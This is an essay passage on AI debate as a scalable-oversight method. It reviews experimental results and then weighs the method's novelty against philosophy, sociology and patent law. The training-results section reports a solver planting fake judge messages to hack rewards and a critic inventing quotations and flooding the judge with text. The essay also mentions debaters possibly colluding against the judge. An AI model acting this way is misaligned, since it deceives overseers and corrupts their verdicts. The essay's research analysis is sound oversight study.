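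Parrish and colleagues were the first to test this, and reported in two 2022 papers that debate doesn't help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) had more encouraging results. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) covered a wider range of tasks. Arnesen, Rein and Michael also trained the debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).

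| Study | Debaters | Judges | Hidden from the judge | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish, 2022 | People | People | Most of the story | No arguments | No gain from one or two turns |
| Michael, 2023 | People; GPT-4 in some debates | People | The story, apart from quotations | One adviser, wrong half the time | 84% with debate, 74% with the adviser; no clear benefit with GPT-4 |
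| Khan, 2024 | Language models | Weaker models and people | The story, apart from quotations | Judges with no help | Models rose from 48% to 76%, people from 60% to 88% |
| Kenton, 2024 | Language models | Weaker models | The text in some tasks, nothing in others | One adviser; no help | Beat the adviser; beat no help reliably only with hidden text |
| Arnesen, 2024 | Models trained by self-play | A language model | The story, apart from quotations | The same debaters before training; trained advisers | Gain of about 4 points from training debaters, none from training advisers |

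In the 2022 experiments, arguments written by people who knew the story did not help judges, but snippets of the story picked out by a person did. Quotations may therefore explain much of the success of the later experiments. A judge who has never seen the story and has to decide why a character left home will learn a lot from one genuine quotation about it, whoever supplies it.

### Missing facts and weaker reasoning

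Hiding a story from the judge is a good model of a trial, because jurors didn't see the events and learn about them in pieces from the lawyers. It is a worse model of supervising a superhuman system, because the judge could do the task after reading the story for an hour. A person who oversees a very capable AI may have every relevant document and still fail to see what follows from them.

The evidence for debate is weaker when the judge can see everything the debaters can. In 2024, Kenton's team found that debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone in mathematics, coding and logic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that even in the story experiments, the advantage shrinks if the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of it came from finding evidence rather than from better checking.

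That paper, by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal, is one of the better tests so far of judges with weaker reasoning. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and the same model, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed. The judge saw the whole problem and the whole solution. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the judges, could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it was judging, could solve 62.5%.

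The baseline was a single adviser who defends its own solution. The gains below are in percentage points, on a score that averages how well the judge recognises right solutions and how well it recognises wrong ones. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the solution itself in the cases it got right.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, with the adviser | Judge checked, with debate |
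|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Where debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so it couldn't help. Once a critic had spoken, those judges also stopped checking and summarised the disagreement, as a juror might summarise testimony, although they could have tested the critic's claim.

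Five pairs of models are too few to establish why debate works for some pairs and fails for others. The paper reports that the gap between critic and judge predicts whether debate works, while the judge's raw ability does not. In a June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) says debate helps when the judge is above some threshold of capability. The size of the gain is also uncertain. In the largest Qwen pair, a simpler prompt for the judge reduced the gain from 14.0 points to 7.3, mainly because the judge did better with the single adviser.

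Rebuttals made almost no difference. In the pairs where debate helped, judges who read only the solution and the critic's opening gave the same verdict as judges who read the full exchange 94% to 99% of the time. A single criticism was enough, which fits poorly with the 2018 idea that a long exchange can settle questions a short one can't. It may also mean that these tasks were easy to settle, since one failing test case is enough to reject a program.

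In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) asked what happens as the gap between judge and debaters grows. They rated models by playing them against each other in four games, including debate, and compared each rating with the model's general ability. More able models were better judges, but more able debaters were no better at misleading judges. One would hope for this result, since a stronger liar also faces a stronger opponent. On one of the four question sets, however, more able models weren't noticeably better judges.

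They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 Elo points above the overseer, a gap at which the stronger chess player would expect to score about 91%. The estimate was 51.7% for debate and at most 13.5% for the other games. Debate did much better than the others, but a judge choosing between two answers would be right half the time by guessing. The setup also assumes that the two debaters oppose each other, and the paper warns that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

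### The adviser who is wrong half the time

Many of the gains in these studies are relative to "consultancy", the single adviser in the tables. In the usual version, the researchers choose the adviser's side at random, so the adviser defends a false answer half the time. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human feedback, where a person hears only from the system whose work they are rating.

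Suppose a judge would be right 80% of the time alone, but always agrees with a persuasive adviser that argues for the right answer only half the time. With the adviser, the judge's accuracy falls to 50%. If the judge were right 75% of the time after a debate, that would be 25 points better than with the adviser but 5 points worse than with no help.

Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues found a similar result when they tested Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after hearing the adviser and from 85.3% to 79.0% after a debate, though the drop after debate could be due to chance. Debate reduced accuracy less than the adviser did, but the judge was more accurate without either.

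Elasky and his co-authors made the comparison fairer by letting the adviser argue for the answer it believed. In the programming tasks, they also gave the judge two independent advisers, in case debate was winning only because it used more computing power. The second adviser added more advocacy but no independent check, and it didn't close the gap.

### People as judges

The largest recent test on people, with 507 participants across five experiments, comes from the same paper by Carro and colleagues. Its questions were about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, in three short turns each. No information was hidden from the judges, but they weren't experts. The researchers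 also arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed.

People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after one debate. With a single adviser, wrong half the time, it stayed roughly the same, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

This result is encouraging but smaller than it sounds. The percentages correspond to 53 of 92 people being right after the debate, up from 38. If all 92 had answered by tossing a coin, at least 53 would have been right about one time in eleven. The debate group also started ten points below the adviser's group, so it had more room to improve. The experiment shows fairly well that debate can move people away from a false belief, but it is less clear that they end up reliable.

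An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), found a similar pattern on a subject where people had much stronger views. People with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, to 70.1%, while an adviser who was right half the time lowered it by 1.3%.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether judges gain from discussing the case, as juries are supposed to. Small groups of people were 63.0% accurate after reading the debate and 62.2% accurate after discussing it. Combining separate votes, with more weight for confident judges, gave 65.3% accuracy. Confidence was informative here, since people who were at least 75% sure after a debate were right 74% of the time.

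Panels of AI judges fared worse. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. A lone dissenter changed its answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for members of the majority. In panels of identical models, dissenters who were right changed their answers more often than dissenters who were wrong. But discussion improved the accuracy of a panel of seven drawn from different models, from 58.3% to 64.3%.

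The paper's title contrasts people with weaker models, and its results for single model judges are mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but cut that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The comparison with people isn't quite fair, though. Most of the models could already answer more than 80% of the questions correctly, so debate could raise their accuracy only slightly but could lower it a lot. The researchers also gave models false beliefs mostly by telling them in their instructions what to believe, so a model that keeps a false belief may only be following instructions.

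### What training adds

The 2018 proposal was for a way to train debaters, but most of these experiments trained none. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the proposal. A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each answer was right. In one version, training rewarded the solver for convincing the judge. In the other, a critic trained alongside the solver argued that the solution was wrong before the judge decided, and earned whatever the solver lost. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

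Without a critic, the solver learned to manipulate the judge by inserting text made to look as if it came from the judge or an opponent. Such text appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them later. Its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse, a failure known as reward hacking.

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver kept its gains. At its best, the solver answered 74.7% of new problems correctly, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. The two-point improvement from adding a critic is modest, and the stability probably matters more, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

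The critic, however, was not reliably honest. The researchers instructed it to confirm correct solutions, but its rewards favoured attack, and by late in training it rarely conceded anything. When they weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question. When they did not limit the length of its arguments, it soon won almost every debate by overwhelming the judge with text. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads to this kind of exploitation by default unless developers restrict the players, and they mention a concurrent experiment in which spurious criticisms did fool the judge more and more often.

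Others have had less success with training both sides. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and up to 50 criticisms of each solution, then selecting the ones that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions this way made them less accurate, and adding a critic fixed this. Selecting the criticisms as well brought no measurable further improvement. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that an untrained critic did no better than no critic.

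Both findings could be right. Selecting among 50 solutions to a single problem can't teach a model a trick that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge. An ordinary critic may be good enough until the solver has learned such tricks. Arcadia's test covered only a few dozen problems, so it could have missed a small benefit.

Theory doesn't guarantee that a protocol will work in practice either. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Hannah Guan and Charles Hou describe training language models in prover-estimator debate, the protocol meant to deal with obfuscated arguments. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

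### Where the two records agree

Courtroom and AI studies agree most clearly on the effect of a single partisan advocate. One partisan lawyer tilted the evidence in every case, and an AI adviser assigned a random side usually leaves judges no better off, or worse off, unless it can reveal parts of a text they cannot see. In both fields, adding an opponent removes much of the damage. The 1972 finding on bias also resembles the finding that people gave up false beliefs after a debate, though many model judges did not.

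Block and Parker's result also fits the newer work, since an opponent who knows nothing extra is of little use in either setting. Their adversarial procedure did better when the opponent had a clue to the hidden fact, and debate between models helped when the critic could recognise errors that the judge would have missed.

The AI and legal experiments differ on why opponents help. AI debaters in the story experiments seem to succeed by bringing out evidence, whereas the law-student partisans brought out no more evidence than neutral lawyers did. This is partly because the AI experiments compare debate with one partisan or with no adviser, and almost never with a second adviser whose only job is to help the judge. They therefore can't show that adversarial procedure is better than inquisitorial procedure, which is what Langbein and his critics disagree about.

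Debate may also amplify the help that adversarial procedure gives the weaker side. Two partisan lawyers raised the weaker side's share of the case from 25% to 36%. Most debate experiments give each side the same number of words, so a false answer with almost no support gets half of them. That might explain why judges who were already right sometimes got worse, though nobody seems to have tested this.

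A fairly simple experiment could separate the effects of the courtroom from those of training. Researchers would train one copy of a model to convince a judge without an opponent, train another by debate, and leave a third untrained. All three would answer new questions, and the judge would rule on each answer twice, once alone and once after hearing a critic. If the critic made the judge more accurate about the untrained copy's answers, that would be a courtroom effect, because it needs no training. If the debate-trained copy gave more correct answers than the other two before any critic spoke, that would be a training effect. Kenton and colleagues measured something close to this training effect in their two-point result, but only in mathematics and with a model as the judge.

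Some judges should hear a neutral adviser instead of the critic, to match the legal experiments. Kenton and colleagues tried a version of this by rewarding the critic for leading the judge to the true verdict, but the critic learned only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too hard to persuade. The judges should also be people who can see every document but can't answer the questions alone. The debaters should choose their own answers, as in the 2018 proposal.

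## Tests of novelty, and how debate fares on each

Even a clear result from such an experiment would not settle whether debate is new. It might show that most of the benefit comes from training, but that would not persuade someone who thinks a new use of an old contest isn't a new thing. The answer depends on how "new" is defined, and philosophers, sociologists and courts have proposed several definitions that lead to different conclusions about debate.

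### Hesse on analogy

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, studied how scientists reason from a familiar system to an unfamiliar one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates her account with the billiard ball model of a gas. The positive analogy consists of properties that balls and molecules share, such as mass, and the negative analogy consists of those they don't, such as colour, which only the balls have. The neutral analogy consists of properties that scientists don't yet know to be shared or not, such as whether molecules present the same size of target as balls when they collide.

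Debate has two possible source systems, and they transfer different things.

| | From proof systems with two opponents | From adversarial trials |
|---|---|---|
| Carries over | The narrowing of a dispute to one simple question | A lay judge who depends on each side to expose the other |
| Does not carry over | A judge who always gets that question right | Assigned sides and the threat of perjury charges |
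| Still unknown | Whether real arguments are sturdy enough for the newer theorems | Whether opponents help people who can already see all the evidence |

Hesse also distinguishes formal from material analogy. A pendulum and an oscillating electric circuit are formally analogous because the same equation describes both. Echoes and reflections are materially analogous because anyone can see the likeness without a theory. Debate resembles a proof system formally and a trial materially. A theorem about proof systems can therefore apply to debate if its assumptions hold, while the courtroom is only a source of experience about how people behave.

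Hesse's strictest condition is that the two systems must not differ in any essential property. Physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat to a flowing fluid, then discovered that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Hesse thought this difference made the analogy unacceptable. It is just as central to the PSPACE theorem that the judge answers the last question reliably, and people aren't reliable. By Hesse's test, then, debate is something new when a person judges it, though it is an old proof system if the judge is an error-free program.

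The encyclopedia's objection is that what counts as essential depends on what someone wants to infer. That seems right for debate, since the judge's mistakes rule out a guarantee of honesty but matter much less to a researcher who only wants ideas for better rules.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden describes three ways of producing new ideas. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an accepted style of thinking. Transformational creativity changes the rules of that style. To propose that benzene is a ring, for example, Kekulé had to drop the rule that all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms. His proposal opened up a new branch of chemistry.

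Debate is plainly combinational in Boden's sense. It joins self-play, a model that predicts human verdicts, and argument between opponents. Boden counts analogy as a kind of combination, so debate's analogies with trials and proofs are combinational too.

Debate could also be called transformational. People who trained AI systems on human ratings had mostly assumed that the rater could judge the result unaided. Dropping that assumption lets developers at least try to train systems on work that nobody can check, which seems similar to Kekulé's ring. But amplification had already dropped it, as had Christiano's essay about paying experts to persuade a layperson. Debate changed who picks the next question, a smaller change within the same style. Boden admits that the line between exploratory and transformational is blurred, since any change of rules, however trivial, permits something that was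 impossible before. Under her categories, debate is combinational and exploratory, and I would reserve "transformational" for dropping the assumption, a step debate shares with amplification.

Boden also separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. In *Creativity in a Nutshell* she imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* but compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl's remark is no less creative because Shakespeare made it first, though it might be if an adult had been steering the conversation that way. Irving's case probably falls somewhere between these two. He seems not to have copied the debate systems of the 1990s, but he had trained in a field where weak verifiers and strong provers were everyday subjects. The training game was new to its inventors, but they already knew the contest inside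 it, since Christiano had earlier called it "classical".

### Unusual combinations of sources

Some researchers try to measure novelty by counting. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, looked at every pair of works cited together in 17.9 million papers. They counted how often each pair of journals appeared, then compared this with a randomly reshuffled network in which every paper kept its number of citations. The resulting *z*-score is positive for pairs more common than chance and negative for rarer ones. In 1980 the journals *Tetrahedron* and *Experientia* scored 21.55, a very ordinary pairing, while *Tetrahedron* and *Life Sciences* scored −17.67.

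A paper's median score measures how conventional its sources are overall, while its tenth-percentile score indicates whether some of them are unusual. Uzzi and colleagues then checked which papers became hits, meaning the most-cited 5% after eight years.

| Sources | Papers that became hits |
|---|---|
| Highly conventional, with an unusual fringe | 9.11% |
| Highly conventional, no unusual fringe | 5.82% |
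| Less conventional, with an unusual fringe | 5.33% |
| Less conventional, no unusual fringe | 2.05% |

They mention Darwin as an example of balancing the two, because *On the Origin of Species* begins with the familiar practice of breeding dogs, cattle and birds.

The 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues has 33 references, which make 528 pairs. About half the references concern machine learning or game-playing programs. Seven concern the psychology of belief and reasoning, mostly why people accept bad arguments for conclusions they already hold. Ten of the 33 appeared in journals, and the rest are preprints, conference papers, books and web pages. The method can therefore score only 45 of the 528 pairs.

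The lowest-scoring tenth of those 45 pairs might still be unusual. Six of the journal articles are about psychology, and one, in the *Journal of Algorithms*, is about counting primes. Pairing the primes article with each of the six gives six odd combinations, or 13% of the total, which is enough to fill that tenth. But the score is unstable for journals that are rarely cited together. If chance predicts 0.01 joint citations, with a standard deviation of 0.1, a single joint citation gives a *z*-score of about 10, which makes the pair look very conventional.

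The measure therefore can't establish whether debate is new. By eye, the reference list looks like conventional machine learning with some psychology, which is close to the profile that Uzzi and colleagues associate with highly cited papers. But the unusual pairing in the list is Go programs with human bias. The disputed pairing, AI training with proof systems or trials, barely appears, because the list includes one complexity textbook and no legal scholarship.

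More generally, the method detects what authors cite, which may differ from what they used, and it misses earlier work they unknowingly reinvented. It also compares journals instead of ideas, and the hit rates measure attention, which a paper can get without being original.

### Merton on multiple discovery

The sociologist Robert Merton called discoveries that several people make independently "multiples". Two earlier sociologists had listed about 150 cases. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton writes that multiples suggest discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough people are paying attention to the problem. He noticed that this hypothesis was itself a multiple, since people had been rediscovering it for centuries.

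The chemist and physicist Henry Cavendish left many of his findings unpublished, and others later rediscovered them. *Classics in Historiography of Science* cites this example from Merton's work, along with his bolder claim that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning discoveries made independently by more than one person. If he is right, the discoveries that need explaining are those made only once.

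The conditions for debate were in place by early 2018. Self-play had just produced superhuman programs for three board games, a 2017 method could predict human preferences, and a few researchers were worrying about how to supervise answers that people couldn't check. Merton's account implies that someone would have proposed debate before long.

The core of debate, a contest before a limited judge, is old, and it also looks like what Merton called a multiple, a discovery made independently more than once. Complexity theorists and economists each worked out what such a judge can learn from opposed parties, apparently without much contact, although they proved different things. Kovařík and Carey then seem to have rebuilt something very like the economists' model in AI research. The training game so far has no known second inventor. Christiano co-wrote the papers on preference learning, amplification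 and debate, so the similarities among them are poor evidence of independent discovery.

### What a patent examiner would make of it

American patent law has a more practical definition of novelty, because money depends on it. Under the U.S. Code, a new use of a known process or machine is itself a process, and according to a note in the 2018 edition, an inventor may patent that use if it meets the other conditions. The known process or machine remains unpatentable. In *Matter of the Application of Walter L. Hack* (1957), the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals accepted that seeing a use for a material in another field can take "intuitive genius of the highest order", but held that such insight had never entitled anyone to a patent on an old product.

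The invention must also not be obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* (2007), which concerned an accelerator pedal. Some existing pedals could slide towards the driver, and some had electronic sensors that signalled to the engine's computer how far the driver had pressed. Steven Engelgau patented a sliding pedal with a sensor on its fixed pivot. A trial court found the design obvious, but an appeals court reversed and said the question needed a full trial. One of its reasons was that the designer of the closest earlier pedal had been trying to solve a different problem, how to keep the force needed to press the pedal constant.

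The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It reasoned that familiar things often have obvious uses beyond their original purpose, and that a combination of known parts is probably obvious if the parts work as they usually do and the results are predictable. It also held that obviousness should be judged from the perspective of an ordinary designer, regardless of what the inventor had in mind.

Suppose Irving and his co-authors had applied for a patent in May 2018. The application might have failed immediately because courts refuse patents on abstract ideas, but the remaining tests are still informative. A broad claim to any scheme in which two experts argue and the more persuasive one earns a reward would probably have failed. Christiano's essay describes that scheme as a model for training AI, and if the essay dates from about 2015, it was too old for the one-year grace period that protects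 inventors from their own publications.

A narrower claim, covering self-play between debaters who choose their own answers, is stronger. The problem and every part of the method were already known. Complexity theorists had built debate systems for another purpose, but that difference wouldn't help the applicants, just as the earlier pedal's different purpose didn't help Engelgau. However, nobody could predict the result. An engineer who attaches a sensor to a pedal knows that it will report the pedal's position, whereas "AI safety via debate" calls it an empirical question whether debate works, and the first trials with people went badly. The narrower claim therefore seems new and probably not obvious.

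The Court also warned against hindsight, the temptation to read an invention back into earlier work. Anyone who already knows about AI debate faces that temptation when reading the 1995 paper about a busy voter and two candidates.

### Where the verdicts conflict

Most of the disagreement comes from treating debate as one thing. The verdicts line up better once the contest is separate from the training.

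| Test | Two opponents before a weaker judge | Training the debaters on the verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Hesse | Old if the judge never errs, new if the judge is a person | New, since neither source system trains its advocates this way |
| Boden | Familiar even to the inventors | A new combination, in a style that amplification opened |
| Uzzi and colleagues | No usable score | No usable score |
| Merton | Discovered several times | Discovered once, so far |
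| Patent law | Already in Christiano's essay | New, and probably not obvious |

One of the two remaining conflicts comes from the human judge. Under Merton's approach, the theorists' contest and the 2018 contest are the same discovery because they have the same structure, but under Hesse's they are different, because replacing an error-free program with a person removes the property that made the theorem true. Hesse's approach is probably the better one for someone who wants guarantees from debate.

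The other comes from how the inventors reached the idea. Boden's and Merton's tests depend on what Irving and Christiano already knew, so a dated notebook could change the result of either. It would make almost no difference under patent law, which uses an imaginary person of ordinary skill as the standard. That person is hard to picture here, because an ordinary machine-learning researcher in 2018 had probably never heard of a refereed game, and an ordinary complexity theorist might have found the contest obvious but the training baffling.

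### Two other proposals

Irving and colleagues end the 2018 paper by noting that there were now two proposals for aligning strong systems using human preferences, amplification and debate. They reason that if there are two, there are probably more, and they encourage readers to look for them. This suggests that they saw debate as one of several possible approaches rather than a singular discovery.

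Learning from human preferences, the 2017 method that debate builds on, draws on much older work. In this method, a person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one, and a model learns to predict such choices and supplies the reward. The psychologist Louis Thurstone modelled paired comparisons in 1927. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry studied the formula that the 2017 method uses, in which an option three times as strong as its rival wins three times out of four. Several years before the 2017 paper, Riad Akrour and colleagues trained simple controllers from human comparisons. Christiano and his co-authors cited that work and presented their own contribution as scaling it to deep neural networks. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Under *KSR*, preference learning looks more obvious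 than debate, because its parts had already been used together for the same purposes on a smaller scale.

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) took up the invitation to search, and its title is modelled on that of *AI safety via debate*. One model predicts what a person will believe about a question after hearing every relevant argument. A second model is rewarded for finding arguments that shift the prediction. Suppose the predictor expects the person to end up 70% sure that a bridge is safe, and the second model finds a report of rust that would lower this to 20%. The predictor learns to start nearer 20%, unless a further argument, such as a record of repairs, would push the figure back up. Training should settle on a prediction that no argument moves. The predictor corresponds to the price in a prediction market, and the second model to a trader with inside information.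 Economists had been designing such markets for decades, including schemes that pay traders for moving the price in the right direction. Hubinger's training game was new, but it was hardly an independent discovery, since he already knew about debate.

Debate is fairly typical of the three, each of which combines an old idea with a new way of using it to train neural networks. It differs from the others in that its closest precursors were outside machine learning, in complexity theory, law and economics. Preference learning had precursors within machine learning that its inventors could hardly have missed.

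### The dispute about reinvention

Economists have complained about this distance. Christiano worried that people who delegate to much more capable AI systems could gradually lose control of them. In 2019 Robin Hanson objected that economists' long-standing work on delegation, known as principal-agent theory, gives no reason to expect disaster merely because the agent is cleverer than the principal. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed that literature in 2020 and found that its models rarely include an agent far more capable than its principal. They concluded that it neither contradicted Christiano's worry nor provided much information about it.

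That result partly vindicates the alignment researchers, who had not simply ignored a finished theory. But Milgrom and Roberts had studied a problem much closer to scalable oversight, in which a decision maker with little knowledge or sophistication relies on better-informed parties. Their paper is about persuasion, so someone searching for work on delegation could easily miss it.

Debate researchers have mostly conceded that complexity theorists came first. Christiano asked for existing research in an early essay, and Irving's recent papers credit the theorists. Merton observed that few scientists stay calm on learning that their work is "only" a rediscovery, but debate researchers have been quite relaxed about it, perhaps because they care more about whether the method works than about who thought of it.

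### Whether pedigree matters

Someone building these systems could reply that the dispute over novelty doesn't matter. To them, the important question is whether debate keeps a superhuman system honest, even if theorists already described the contest in 1976.

This answers arguments about credit well, but it is less useful as advice for research, because knowing the earlier idea that an approach came from can show people where to look for failures. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes scientists probing a model's neutral analogies to learn which hold. Niels Bohr's model of the atom matched hydrogen well, and physicists learned its limits by applying it to atoms with more than one electron.

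The earlier work that debate drew on would have suggested some useful ways to test it. Since 2008, theorists designing proofs for cloud computing had been asking how to keep the honest prover's work manageable. Anyone using those proofs as a model for debate in 2018 would have asked how much computing an honest debater needs. Irving and colleagues did list unlimited computing power among the simplifications in their theory, but only Barnes's trials with people showed how much trouble that assumption could cause. The legal experiments would also have suggested comparing debaters with a neutral adviser.

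In the training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a solver planted fake messages from the judge in its own answers. Nobody would have expected this from knowing about proof systems or courts, where a barrister can't speak in the judge's voice. Machine learning did offer some reason to expect it, and the 2018 paper itself notes that ordinary AI systems can learn to fool their reward functions. The failures people look for therefore depend partly on which field they think debate came from, so the three views have some practical importance.

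An older idea can also mislead the researchers who borrow from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts how some nineteenth-century physicists compared atoms to tuning forks and looked for musical harmonics in the light atoms give off. Quantum theory provided the real explanation, which had nothing to do with harmonics. The comparison with PSPACE may have misled debate researchers in a milder way, by making the number of turns look like the source of debate's power. In the tests by Elasky and colleagues, a single criticism was usually enough.
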